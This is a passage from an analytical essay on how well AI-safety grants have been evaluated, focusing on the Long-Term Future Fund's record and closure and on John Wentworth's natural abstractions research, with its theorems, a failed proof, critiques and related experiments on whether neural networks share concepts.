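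Money was probably a smaller obstacle. Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested Sempere's review, thought that a fund could reasonably spend 2 to 8% of its budget on evaluation, but doubted that funders would want to. Two percent of all the Long-Term Future Fund's grants would have been about $700,000. Another commenter estimated that $60,000 would pay a very competent person to review grants for four to six months. Someone else suggested automatically emailing each grantee the goals from their application, asking how well they had met them, and having a person check a random sample of the answers. Grantees would still be grading themselves, but the fund would ask every grantee the same question, not only the grantees it found interesting.

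### Scattered evidence from the fund

The fund did publish notes on the outcomes of individual grants. The report for May 2023 to March 2024 describes a handful of grants at length, including those to Mukobi and Clymer, with updates on what had happened since. The notes are fairly frank. In one of them, Zhang wrote that Robert Miles, who had received another $121,575, had released no new videos for about a year before putting out a long one. Zhang also quoted an unnamed senior researcher who strongly disputed the report's praise for grants on sparse autoencoders, a method for interpreting neural networks. But the fund chose to describe these grants because they were interesting and showed the range of its work, so they can't be used to estimate how often its grants succeeded.

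Parikh once did a check that comes closer to a success rate. Parikh spent twenty minutes looking up about 18 people who had received early-career grants, and found at least 14 (78%) doing work clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or global catastrophic risks. The other four were hard to place in that time. Parikh took this as moderate evidence that the fund's grantees were not ending up as "bycatch", meaning people a movement draws in but has no useful role for, but did not think it should change other people's minds much.

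That seems about right. If the 18 were a random sample, which Parikh did not claim, the true share could be from about 55% to 91%. Having a relevant job is also a low bar for a grant meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Another reader objected that people who win grants are unusually persistent and accomplished, so they were never likely to become bycatch. Many of them might have found such jobs without the money.

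The obvious comparison is with applicants who narrowly missed out. In mid-2023 the fund was so short of money that it temporarily held back about the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared its bar. It expected to make several of them later, but presumably not all. The fund had judged these applicants good enough to support, so looking up those who never got the money would have given a rough idea of what happens without a grant. No one seems to have made this comparison.

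*A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, which one of the fund's managers wrote in late 2024 to persuade donors, relies on a weaker test. The manager believed that many people now doing good work on existential risk owed much of their start to the fund, and invited readers to think of junior researchers they respected and search for each name together with the fund's. The search may well turn up many grants, but it starts from people who succeeded, so it doesn't show how many grants led to success. If the fund had supported 50 of the field's 100 most respected young researchers, the search would give the same result whether the fund had made 60 such grants or 600.

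The manager acknowledged that a complete case would require cost-effectiveness estimates and comparisons with other uses of the money. The manager also wrote that the experience of being a grantee "can often be quite poor", which funders rarely mention, and hoped that more mentorship and an organization around the trainees would help. If so, some grants may have failed because the person was working alone, not because the idea or the person was bad.

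### Giving What We Can's assessment

The only outside assessment of the whole fund after Sempere's seems to be from 2023. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, examined six organizations, including the Long-Term Future Fund, to decide which grantmakers to recommend to donors. It spent about ten researcher-days on each, much of it on planning and correspondence. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it then recommended the Long-Term Future Fund and decided to send it half the budget of its own fund for reducing catastrophic risks. The other half went to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. The researchers found no clear reason to prefer either.

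They thought that the fund had strong applicants and a good basic selection process, and they knew of no clearly better option for donors. They also wanted it to answer applicants faster and to record more and better reasons for its grants. They attributed both problems mainly to a small team facing a sharp rise in applications. The poor records make later evaluation harder, because evaluators can't check the reasoning behind a grant if it wasn't recorded.

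This was largely an assessment of how the fund worked, not of what its grantees had achieved. A good process makes good grants more likely, but ten days would not have been enough to find out whether, for example, the fund's alignment research had influenced anyone. The researchers acknowledged conflicts of interest, a lack of expertise and limited access to information, partly because the fund had not been set up for such a review. (Both organizations were then projects of the same charity, Effective Ventures.)

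Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, a companion assessment of the Longview fund, gives more basic reasons for caution. Experts on catastrophic risk often disagree about whether a grant's effect is positive or negative. Much of the work is new, no measure of success is widely accepted, and there is rarely feedback linking a project to an effect. If this is right, a longer review would have described the fund's grants better but might not have settled how much good they did.

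In *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can listed a new evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund among its next priorities, but the fund closed before one appeared.

### Closure and a successor

Parikh announced the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund on August 11, 2026. Other funders had taken up much of the same work, and the managers had other projects they considered more valuable. EA Funds started a new fund with a similar purpose and a full-time team, the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh said the new fund did not keep the old name because the old fund's record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and a new team would have started with a reputation it had not earned.

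If Parikh is right, an average success rate for the fund would be less useful than a separate record for each manager. Outsiders can't easily compile those records, because only some of the longer write-ups name the manager who evaluated a grant, and Zhang wrote the notes for the 2023–24 report regardless of who had led each investigation. The fund's private scores would be a much better source.

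Such a record would still be worth having, since several of the managers are still making grants. The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers gave about $0.9 million to the new fund and kept control of roughly $2.8 million, to spend largely through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka started. One reader approved of Lightcone waiving its fees on the transfer but pointed out a more important conflict of interest, since in such a small field some of the money will probably go to friends and former colleagues of the people who hand it out.

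EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports on the new fund's grants, with figures on their size, purpose and assessed impact, and fuller explanations of a representative selection. The totals will include private grants, which the public list omits. The new team asked people to judge it by these reports rather than by its launch announcement. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the staff track what happens to the applications they see. The plans do not include independent evaluations of finished grants, so even prompt, thorough reports might not show how the projects turned out.

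EA Funds promised the first report before the end of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared as of early December. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* describes the new fund as unevaluated because the favorable 2023 verdict applied to a different team. Giving What We Can plans to assess the fund once there are enough grants to review, most likely in early 2027.

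## The theory of natural abstractions and the grants behind it

Few systematic evaluations of alignment grants exist, but we can also learn what the grants produced by following individual researchers' work. Funders backed John Wentworth at least six times between 2019 and 2025, and he wrote about his research throughout. Funders seldom renew grants that disappoint them, so he is an atypical grantee, and his case shows what grants produced when funders thought the research was going well.

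### The grants

In its November 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Wentworth $30,000 for "a theory of abstraction for embedded agency", which he wanted to check against real-world systems. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, as every person and robot is. Habryka wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019) that researchers at MIRI had been excited about ideas Wentworth proposed at a summer program there. One of the main reasons for the grant was that Wentworth was posting his ideas online and getting "substantive engagement and positive comments from several top researchers". This fits Sempere's later finding that people who had already done similar work tended to do well. These are reasons to trust Wentworth, but they don't establish what a successful theory would look like.

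In spring 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Wentworth another $35,000 to develop tools for testing his main idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Four of the six fund managers gave the grant the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score and one didn't score it. The fund wrote that he had "pushed the field of AI safety forward" and that it expected the grant to lead to more work of the same kind.

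Later that year Evan Hubinger evaluated a request for $50,000 for six months of general research, and was "absolutely excited" about open-ended work from someone so experienced. According to the fund's report on late 2021, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, the fund passed the grant to a private funder because such open-ended work might have gone beyond what a charity could pay for. Open-ended work is also harder to evaluate, because almost any good work would count as general research, whereas an outsider can check whether the spring grant led to tools for testing a hypothesis.

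Wentworth then received larger grants of $180,000 in 2022 and $200,000 in 2023. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended the $258,000 mentioned earlier, including $200,000 that it had already awarded as an advance. The six sums come to $753,000. Funders also supported people who worked with Wentworth. A $45,000 grant in 2021 funded a nine-month apprenticeship, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $230,000 for David Lorell, Wentworth's co-author. These bring the disclosed total to about $1.03 million.

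Later funders knew that earlier ones had approved funding, and some of the same people were involved more than once, so the six grants are not independent judgments of the research. Still, the managers had read a good deal of Wentworth's work by 2021, so their scores reflect that work as well as the promise of his application.

### Why different minds might share concepts

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. A water bottle contains a huge number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Wentworth explained the natural abstraction hypothesis as three connected claims. He said that many kinds of minds that learn or evolve in our world will arrive at roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones people already use,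 and that they consist mostly of information that stays relevant far from its source.

One argument for the hypothesis starts from how quickly children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures made of a million black or white dots. A learner who seriously considered every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples would need about that many labeled examples, while a baby needs one or two. So babies must already have strong expectations about what sort of thing a word could refer to. Natural abstractions would explain these expectations, but the expectations could also come from the way human brains are built, in which case an AI might not share them.

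Wentworth came to the problem from biology and finance, which explains the "real-world systems" in the 2019 grant. Biologists say that the bacterium *E. coli* gathers information and acts on it. It tracks the concentration of sugar as it swims, keeps going while the concentration rises, and tumbles in a random direction when the concentration falls. But the biologists' models are large systems of chemical equations in which no variable stands for a goal or a belief. A neural network presents a similar problem, since its internals look like a very large collection of numbers. Wentworth thought that finding the agent in either system first requires knowing what makes "agent" a good high-level description of a lot of low-level activity.

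The theory appeals to alignment researchers because people care about abstractions, such as healthy trees and safe children, and hardly at all about individual particles. If an AI's concepts match ours, developers can state a goal in terms the system already has. Otherwise, they might have to define "tree" from scratch for a system that divides up the world quite differently, and every mistake in the definition would become part of the goal.

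*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) sets out how this might work. Researchers would first clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, so that interpretability methods become reliable. They would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and "retarget the search". If the AI plans by searching for actions that achieve some internally represented goal, and researchers can find where that goal is stored, they could replace it with another of the AI's own concepts, such as what its user actually wants.

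The hypothesis supports only part of this plan. It gives a reason to expect the right concept to be in the network, but an AI can understand what its user wants without trying to bring it about. The plan also requires the AI to have a goal that researchers can locate and replace. Wentworth treats the plan as a typical example of how things could go well, and he works on abstraction because he thinks it is an obstacle for many other plans too.

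### Information at a distance

In the children's game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next. If the message is a single yes or no, and each player passes on the opposite of what they heard 1% of the time, then after 100 players it is right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. A message stays reliable over a very long line only if the players pass it on almost perfectly.

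Wentworth's telephone theorem is about chains in which each link directly affects only the next. Information about the start can be lost along the chain but not regained. Because the amount of information is limited, the loss per step must eventually shrink toward zero. From then on, each step preserves almost all the information that remains. The theorem applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only what is near them in space and time, so an influence has to cross every layer in between to reach anything far away.

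Wentworth's standard example, which he gives in full in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a closed box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds. Even a superintelligence would start with a little uncertainty, so its detailed knowledge of the molecules would soon be useless. It would be left with only what the collisions can't change: the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. For a given gas, knowing the total energy then amounts to knowing the temperature. A human, an alien and a machine trying to predict the gas would therefore all end up using the same few numbers.

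Information can also stay relevant in one place and not in another. When a house broadcasts a television show with a directional antenna, a cone of air on one side of the house carries the whole episode, and the air on the other side carries none of it. The speed of a gear matters throughout the gear but hardly at all outside the gearbox. The theory therefore allows for useful concepts that are local rather than as universal as temperature. It needs to, because most human concepts are about particular kinds of objects.

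In 2022 the theorems were about which information survives, and the claim about minds was still a conjecture. Wentworth told Filan that the mathematics did not yet address which kinds of agents would use these abstractions. He reasoned that an agent that wants to affect distant things can do so only through whatever influence reaches them, so it has to track the same information. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle how a particular mind would store that information.

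### Natural latents

A latent variable is something not directly observed that a model uses to explain observations, such as the temperature behind the motion of many molecules. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies latents that meet two conditions, and calls them natural. The first is mediation, which means that the parts of a system are independent of each other given the latent, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common. The second is redundancy, which means that each part alone is enough to work out the latent. Temperature nearly meets both conditions for well-separated regions of a gas, because a thermometer in any region gives about the same reading, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one region's molecules by studying another's.

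An introductory forum post, also called *Natural Latents*, illustrates the idea with two drawings. Alice draws random green and purple lines, then sends Bob a copy without the purple ones. Bob adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent of the two finished pictures because anyone can see them in either picture and the two sets of purple lines are unrelated.

The main theorem is that a variable that makes the parts independent always determines a variable that each part reveals. The exact version has a short proof. Call the parts X₁ and X₂, and suppose that R is redundant, so that R = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. Suppose also that X₁ and X₂ are independent given another variable, M. (For simplicity, let R and M have finitely many possible values.)

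For a given value m of M, let p be the probability that R = r when M = m. Then f(X₁) = r has probability p, and so does g(X₂) = r. Because X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, the probability that both hold is p × p. But f(X₁) and g(X₂) are always equal, so the probability that both hold is also p. Therefore p = p², and p must be 0 or 1. The same argument works for every r, so only one value of R is possible when M = m. This is true for every m, so R is a function of M.

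Wentworth and Lorell use this to ask when two minds can translate each other's concepts. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but each uses their own latent to explain how X₁ and X₂ are connected. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and because Bob's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent, the theorem implies that his determines hers. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

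No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob's latent might be X₁, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known, so for the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob's latent might instead be X₂, so hers must also be a function of X₂. The redundancy condition is this requirement that her latent be a function of each variable alone.

The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob agree in their predictions and in how they divide the world into parts, and if Bob's latent fully accounts for the connection between those parts. Even then, Alice knows only that her concept is a function of Bob's. She still has to find the function, which could be most of the work if she is a safety researcher and Bob is a neural network.

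### Approximation and two batches of coin flips

Exact natural latents are rare. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes how mathematicians studied closely related questions in the 1970s. Péter Gács and János Körner looked for the most informative variable that can be computed from either of two sources separately. Aaron Wyner looked for the least informative variable that explains the dependence between them. These two variables carry the same amount of information only when what the sources have exactly in common accounts for all of their dependence, which is also the condition for an exact natural latent. Two noisy copies of one coin flip don't meet it. They usually agree, but the only value that can be computed from each copy separately and is certain to match is a constant. Wentworth and Lorell's paper, which has five references, does not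 cite this earlier work.

So the approximate version of the theorem is the one that matters in practice. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Suppose that X₁ leaves at most a bits of uncertainty about R, that X₂ leaves at most b bits, and that X₁ and X₂ still share c bits of information once M is known. Then M leaves at most a + b + c bits of uncertainty about R. Small violations of the conditions therefore weaken the conclusion only slightly. Wentworth and Lorell use the same limit for a and b, which gives a slightly looser bound.

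They illustrate it with a biased coin. Suppose that every bias from 0 (always tails) to 1 (always heads) is equally likely at the start, and that Carol flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. Carol can also estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from either batch alone. If the coin comes up heads 60% of the time, for example, about 95% of batches will contain between 570 and 630 heads.

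Let R be the side that came up more often in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch can nearly always tell which side that was, since a coin that lands heads 60% of the time will produce a batch with more tails less than once in a billion tries. R is in real doubt only if the coin's bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 6%, and the uncertainty about R is then up to one bit. That suggests an average of about 0.06 bits, and Wentworth and Lorell's exact calculation gives 0.058.

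The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so a is 0, and c is 0 because the batches are independent given the bias. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Wentworth and Lorell's looser formula gives 0.12. The actual figure is about 0.041, so the theorem's bound is fairly tight here.

But the majority isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't make the batches independent. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second probably has about 900 too, and "more heads than tails" doesn't convey that. The coin's bias does, but no finite number of flips reveals it exactly, so Carol has to round it, say by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bands. By a rough calculation, one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the band. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, of which about 1 bit remains once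 the band is known. Narrower bands would reduce that remainder but would be harder to identify from a single batch.

Even this textbook case therefore fits only roughly, and how roughly depends on where Carol draws the lines and how the data is divided. Wentworth and Lorell point out that their error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 gives a much better bound than treating them as 1,000 separate parts.

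### From forum posts to papers

Most of the research appeared as posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The early work, up to the telephone theorem, dealt with information that survives perfectly over unlimited distances, and it handled approximation badly. Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents at the end of 2023, mainly to fix this.

The first examples all began with a latent that someone had already guessed, such as the bias of a die. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a way to construct a latent when nobody knows what it is. The method draws a new value for each variable, based on the values of all the others. Together, the new values form an approximate natural latent, with errors comparable to those of the best one. However, the resampled variables may not look much like a concept that a person would recognize.

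In March 2025 Wentworth and Lorell completed a paper for the proceedings of ILIAD, an alignment conference. They later called it "mediocre" in the forum version of *Natural Latents*. The problem was its looser definition, which they call a stochastic natural latent. Such a latent still makes the parts independent, but no part has to reveal it exactly, as long as someone who has seen one part learns nothing more about the latent from another.

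A reader of one of their posts gave a helpful example. The temperature of a bathroom might affect both whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose bumps. Once you have looked at the mirror, the goose bumps tell you almost nothing more about the temperature, but you still don't know what the temperature is. A deterministic natural latent, the kind in the theorem above, would be something like "warm enough for fog or not", which either observation would reveal. (This works only if the fog and the goose bumps change at about the same temperature.)

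Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones give a cleaner guarantee of translation. Wentworth and Lorell suspected that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, so does a deterministic one that is about as good. In April 2025 they offered a $500 prize for a proof, then spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. That August they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected the result to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents. In September they published the new paper, rewritten around deterministic latents, and thanked the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for paying for the work.

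Other researchers then showed that the proof was invalid by finding counterexamples to one of its steps, which could introduce an error of any size. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, from January 2026, they described their unsuccessful attempts to prove the result. They still thought the result was true, because numerical evidence supported it, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might find a proof within a year or two. A new proof followed on August 11, 2026.

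The September paper's main theorem never depended on the failed proof. But for a year the result was less general, because nobody could be sure that the cleaner definition covered all the cases that the looser one did. An evaluator's verdict would still have depended on the date, as with the Moscow hub in Sempere's review, because the proof looked like a major success in September 2025 and like a setback four months later.

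By then Wentworth's main interest had moved on. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he calls natural latents "a major foothold" and describes the search for the next one as wide open. The theory may identify which variables belong in a law about gases, but it doesn't give the law. It also offers little guidance on how a mind should represent the information it keeps. A neural network that learned to predict a gas ought to contain the temperature somewhere, but a researcher would still have to work out where and in what form.

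## Tests, criticism and influence of the natural abstractions work

In spring 2021, no tools existed for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Wentworth to develop some. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim and said he planned to spend at least six months building the tools.

The Long-Term Future Fund would probably have made the grant even for a different project. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant for the fund, found the topic exciting but didn't expect to learn much from the project about whether AI systems will be aligned by default because they share human concepts. Hubinger would have backed a less exciting project, believing that researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure".

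### The missing thermometer

Wentworth had three kinds of experiment in mind. In the first two, he would simulate a physical system in detail and work out what information about one part is still relevant to distant parts. He could then check whether a short summary holds all of that information, and whether people would recognize the summary as one of their concepts. In the third, he would train a model on a simulated world with known abstractions and look for them inside the model. The ultimate goal was an "abstraction thermometer", a program that finds the abstractions in any environment. The hypothesis would pass if the program found things like trees and cars in the real world.

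The first obstacle was computing power. If a chair consisted of 100 patches of wood, each with ten possible states, a table with the probability of every combination would have 10^100 entries. Wentworth already had a method for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and he hoped to treat more complicated systems as roughly linear within small regions. This failed almost at once because of chaos. Which information chaos destroys depends on how the system behaves over its whole range, and a small region doesn't reveal that.

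So Wentworth went back to theory. In September 2021, in the project update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported two results. One was the telephone theorem, which suggested that a program could look for quantities that stay equal in two distant places, without computing the enormous table. The other extended a classic statistical theorem named after Koopman, Pitman and Darmois. Roughly, if a short summary accounts for everything that many variables have in common, nearly all of those variables follow one of a family of simple distributions, such as the normal distribution. He hoped this would provide a compact way to store abstractions. He felt very close to having a program that could take a simulation and return its abstractions, and told a reader in the comments that the test code would take much less time than the theory.

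In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth wrote that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for calculating abstractions by the middle of the year, and that this "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had tried and failed to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A similar attempt on a small network that generated handwritten digits went quite well, but he had not written up either experiment. He later explained that his standard for success with the digits was low, because any natural-looking change to the image counted.

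In late 2023 and early 2024, he and David Lorell spent three to four months on a more ambitious project, an image editor that was supposed to use natural latents inside an image generator so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. It did not work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they called the project "a pretty major mistake". Several weeks of applying the theory to fluids also produced nothing notable.

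Outsiders know about these failures only because Wentworth reported them. A grantee who wrote only about the theorems would look more successful, so an evaluator should be careful not to penalize Wentworth for his openness. Still, the grant was for testing tools, and it mainly produced a theorem. Changing direction was sensible once the linear method had failed. But in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth still proposes to train several networks on data from the physical world and look for what they all represent, which is close to the third experiment of 2021.

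### The 2023 critique

The most thorough evaluation of the research came from other researchers, not from a funder. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, went through Wentworth's posts, wrote out formal versions of the main theorems and checked their understanding with him. (Lang did this work at MATS, which the Long-Term Future Fund also supported.)

"Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques" separated two ideas that readers often treated as one. The first, which it called the universality hypothesis, is that many different minds learn similar abstractions. The second is that these abstractions consist of redundant information. The paper then divided the agenda into nine smaller claims and found that the theorems supported few of them.

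| Claim | Support in early 2023 |
|---|---|
| Good short summaries of the world exist | Largely uncontroversial |
| Most minds draw on the same small set of abstractions | No theorem |
| These abstractions are distinct and don't blend into each other | No theorem |
| Any general mind can learn all of them | No theorem |
| Humans and machine learning models both use them | No theorem, mixed experiments |
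| They are made of redundant information | Suggestive theoretical results |
| Wentworth's mathematical definitions capture redundancy | Informal arguments |
| Most information is not redundant | No theorem |
| This is because influences are local and noise and chaos destroy detail | Informal argument from physics |

The third claim matters because redundancy alone can't explain why some quantities become concepts. For example, any patch of a gear reveals both the gear's speed and its temperature, so it also reveals the speed plus three times the temperature. That sum is just as redundant as the speed and the temperature, but nobody thinks in terms of it.

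Chan, Lang and Jenner found the best-known mathematics sound. They proved the telephone theorem and, apart from some technical conditions, the extended Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Both had been public for about a year and a half without being fully formalized. The results about redundant information were still sketches, and Wentworth told them that one was wrong. He also told them that a proof meant to connect the statistical theorem to abstractions, which he had called "satisfying" in his 2022 update, had failed. He now thought there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false.

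"Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques" urged Wentworth to state his results more precisely, partly so that others could find mistakes. Wentworth replied that he formalized an idea only when he knew the right way to do it, and that academics often formalize the wrong thing to make their work easier to defend. Both points are fair, but later events support the critics. Other researchers were able to refute his and Lorell's 2025 proof about stochastic latents because one of its steps was precise enough for them to find counterexamples.

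### Gaps between the theorems and the claims

The critics' most important objection was that the theory measures how much information a mind has but not how the mind stores it. A well-scrambled message contains the same information as the original, even if unscrambling it would take longer than the age of the universe. Two minds could share every concept in this sense and still be unable to understand each other. This is a large gap, because the hypothesis is useful for alignment mainly if people can recognize an AI's concepts. Wentworth agreed completely and said the problem had been his main topic for the previous month.

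He also agreed that the theorems were too much about infinite distances, and admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected.

Wentworth and his critics disagreed about how to divide a system into parts. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of each reveals something about the other's. But a physicist could also describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, and in that description the redundancy can vanish. Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, so there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, which doesn't mix distant patches of space. One critic replied that it is perfectly reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their center of mass, which mixes all of them. This seems a good counterexample, and Wentworth's argument would need either a rule that excludes it or a demonstration that it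 does no harm.

Wentworth conceded one point outright. He had called it "basically proven" that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information relevant far away. The theorems do not address the summary's size, and he said he had been a bit overexcited.

The later work on natural latents closes some of these gaps, since it handles approximation and its main theorem is fully proved. Wentworth also says that the conditions can to some extent separate a system into distinct concepts, such as the individual wires and transistors of a circuit. But the theorem still assumes a division into parts and gives no way to compute the translation between two minds' concepts, so the problem of the scrambled message remains. It also doesn't show that evolution or machine learning produces minds with natural latents, as the universality hypothesis requires.

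A commenter on the 2025 update doubted that natural latents were much progress. The commenter thought Wentworth had generalized too quickly from a few examples, so the theory lumped together very different things, such as a particular tree and the category "tree". The commenter also argued that concepts like love and humor, which an aligned AI would most need to get right, might depend on having a human kind of mind. The commenter had not followed the research closely since mid-2024, but the objection about human concepts doesn't depend on the details of the mathematics.

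The lack of experiments worried Chan, Lang and Jenner too. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had seemed optimistic about running some soon, but almost two years after the announcement there had been no major test. He replied that he ran experiments to find the right answers quickly, not to produce impressive evidence for others, and that it was hard to know what an experiment would be measuring for the details he was still working out. This is a reasonable way for a researcher to work, but it means a funder has to rely on Wentworth's own sense of whether the theory is on track.

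### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

Other people have tested the universality hypothesis without using Wentworth's theory. The evidence that Chan, Lang and Jenner collected was mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits, and researchers have found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. But an early comparison by Li and colleagues found features in one network that were missing from another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on a problem from algebra and found that the networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the same data in the same sequence.

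McCoy, Min and Linzen found something similar in behavior. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did almost equally well on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

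Animals show a similar mixture. Flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle, but only some species arrange these neurons in a pinwheel pattern. This fits a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which different minds pick up much of the same information but store it differently.

The best-known recent argument for convergence is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola. They compared which things different models treat as similar. For example, they checked whether the photos closest to a given photo in a vision model were also the ones whose captions were closest to its caption in a language model. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, which supports convergence, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

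In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, ran a test closer to what the critics had asked for. A model represents each text as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers trained a system to translate one model's embeddings into another's without showing it any text in both forms. For some pairs of models, it matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without an error, so a translation between at least these models exists and a computer can find it. But the models had all learned from human writing, which already describes the world in human concepts, so the result is weaker evidence about a mind that learned from raw physical data.

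One critic argues on philosophical grounds that even the temperature of a gas, the standard example of a natural abstraction, does not follow from the motion of the molecules alone. A physicist also has to choose which details to lump together and assume something about the early state of the universe. If so, two observers might choose differently. In practice, humans and machines that use similar instruments would probably make much the same choice, but their agreement would depend partly on the observers and not only on the gas.

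Wentworth's grants don't seem to have contributed to any of the experiments on networks. Li and colleagues did their work years before the first grant, and the others started from questions that machine learning researchers were already asking. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought in 2023 that ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on universality, and were unsure whether Wentworth was much closer to a major test than he had been two years earlier. His theory could still add something if it predicted which concepts different networks will share, but nobody seems to have tested such a prediction.

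### Who took up the work

Most of the influence an outsider can trace is on forums. Dozens of later posts and comments link to the April 2021 plan. The 2023 critique was written partly because many newcomers to AI safety were excited about the research, and one of the critique's authors felt that some of them had too optimistic a view of it.

Interest in natural abstractions had faded by the time that author looked back. The author guessed this was because Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentored at MATS, and because other topics, such as testing models for dangerous behavior, had become popular. Some people might also have quietly grown more pessimistic. The author stood by the criticisms and still found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic than my views".

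Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full time. Besides Wentworth and Lorell, it names Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat, who has developed a related theory of concepts called condensation. The survey's list of outputs is a poor measure of Wentworth's influence, since it also includes *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *Contrapositive Natural Abstraction* shows his influence more clearly, since its author took up the hypothesis after reading Wentworth, but they later added a note that their focus had shifted substantially. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), which argues against the hypothesis, grew out of conversations at a fellowship that the Long-Term Future Fund paid for.

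Wentworth became less hopeful about the field over the course of his yearly accounts. In 2022 he thought alignment researchers were converging on the problem of abstraction from several directions, and gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would mainly work on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Two years later he had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on a common approach, and expected to do more of the work himself. He still thought he and Lorell had achieved far more than he would have predicted in 2020 for two people, but they estimated they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel on track.

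No alignment method that AI developers use appears to depend on the theory. Wentworth never promised one by now. In 2022 he estimated that his plan would take about eight years from 2021, including five to turn the theory into something that works. His own standard in *The Plan* (2021) was that "if the theory doesn't work in practice, then we're still confused".

### The grant in 2021 and in 2026

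An evaluator at the end of 2021 would have found that Wentworth had done the work and explained it in public, but had not built the tools. He had published a new theorem and a frank account of what had gone wrong, so the grant would have scored well on publication. Senior researchers were reading him, though it was too early to expect others to have built much on the theorem, and any effect on the risk from AI was years away. Someone who shared Hubinger's view of tenure would have called the grant a success, but someone who went by the purpose on the grant list would have called it a partial failure with a good excuse.

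Five years later, the case for the published work is stronger, because the telephone theorem has a formal proof and led toward a more general theory. The tools, which seemed merely delayed in 2021, are still not ready after several larger grants, so the case for them is weaker. A small group of researchers uses the ideas, and a wider group has read and argued about them. There is still no sign that any developer has built, tested or held back an AI system differently because of the theory. If Wentworth's eight-year estimate was right, that could change by 2029, unless developers build the systems he is worried about first.

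## Power-seeking theorems and learning-theoretic alignment

Like Wentworth, Alex Turner and Vanessa Kosoy used their grants for mathematics about agents in general. Habryka recommended both grants, relying heavily each time on other researchers' opinions of the work.

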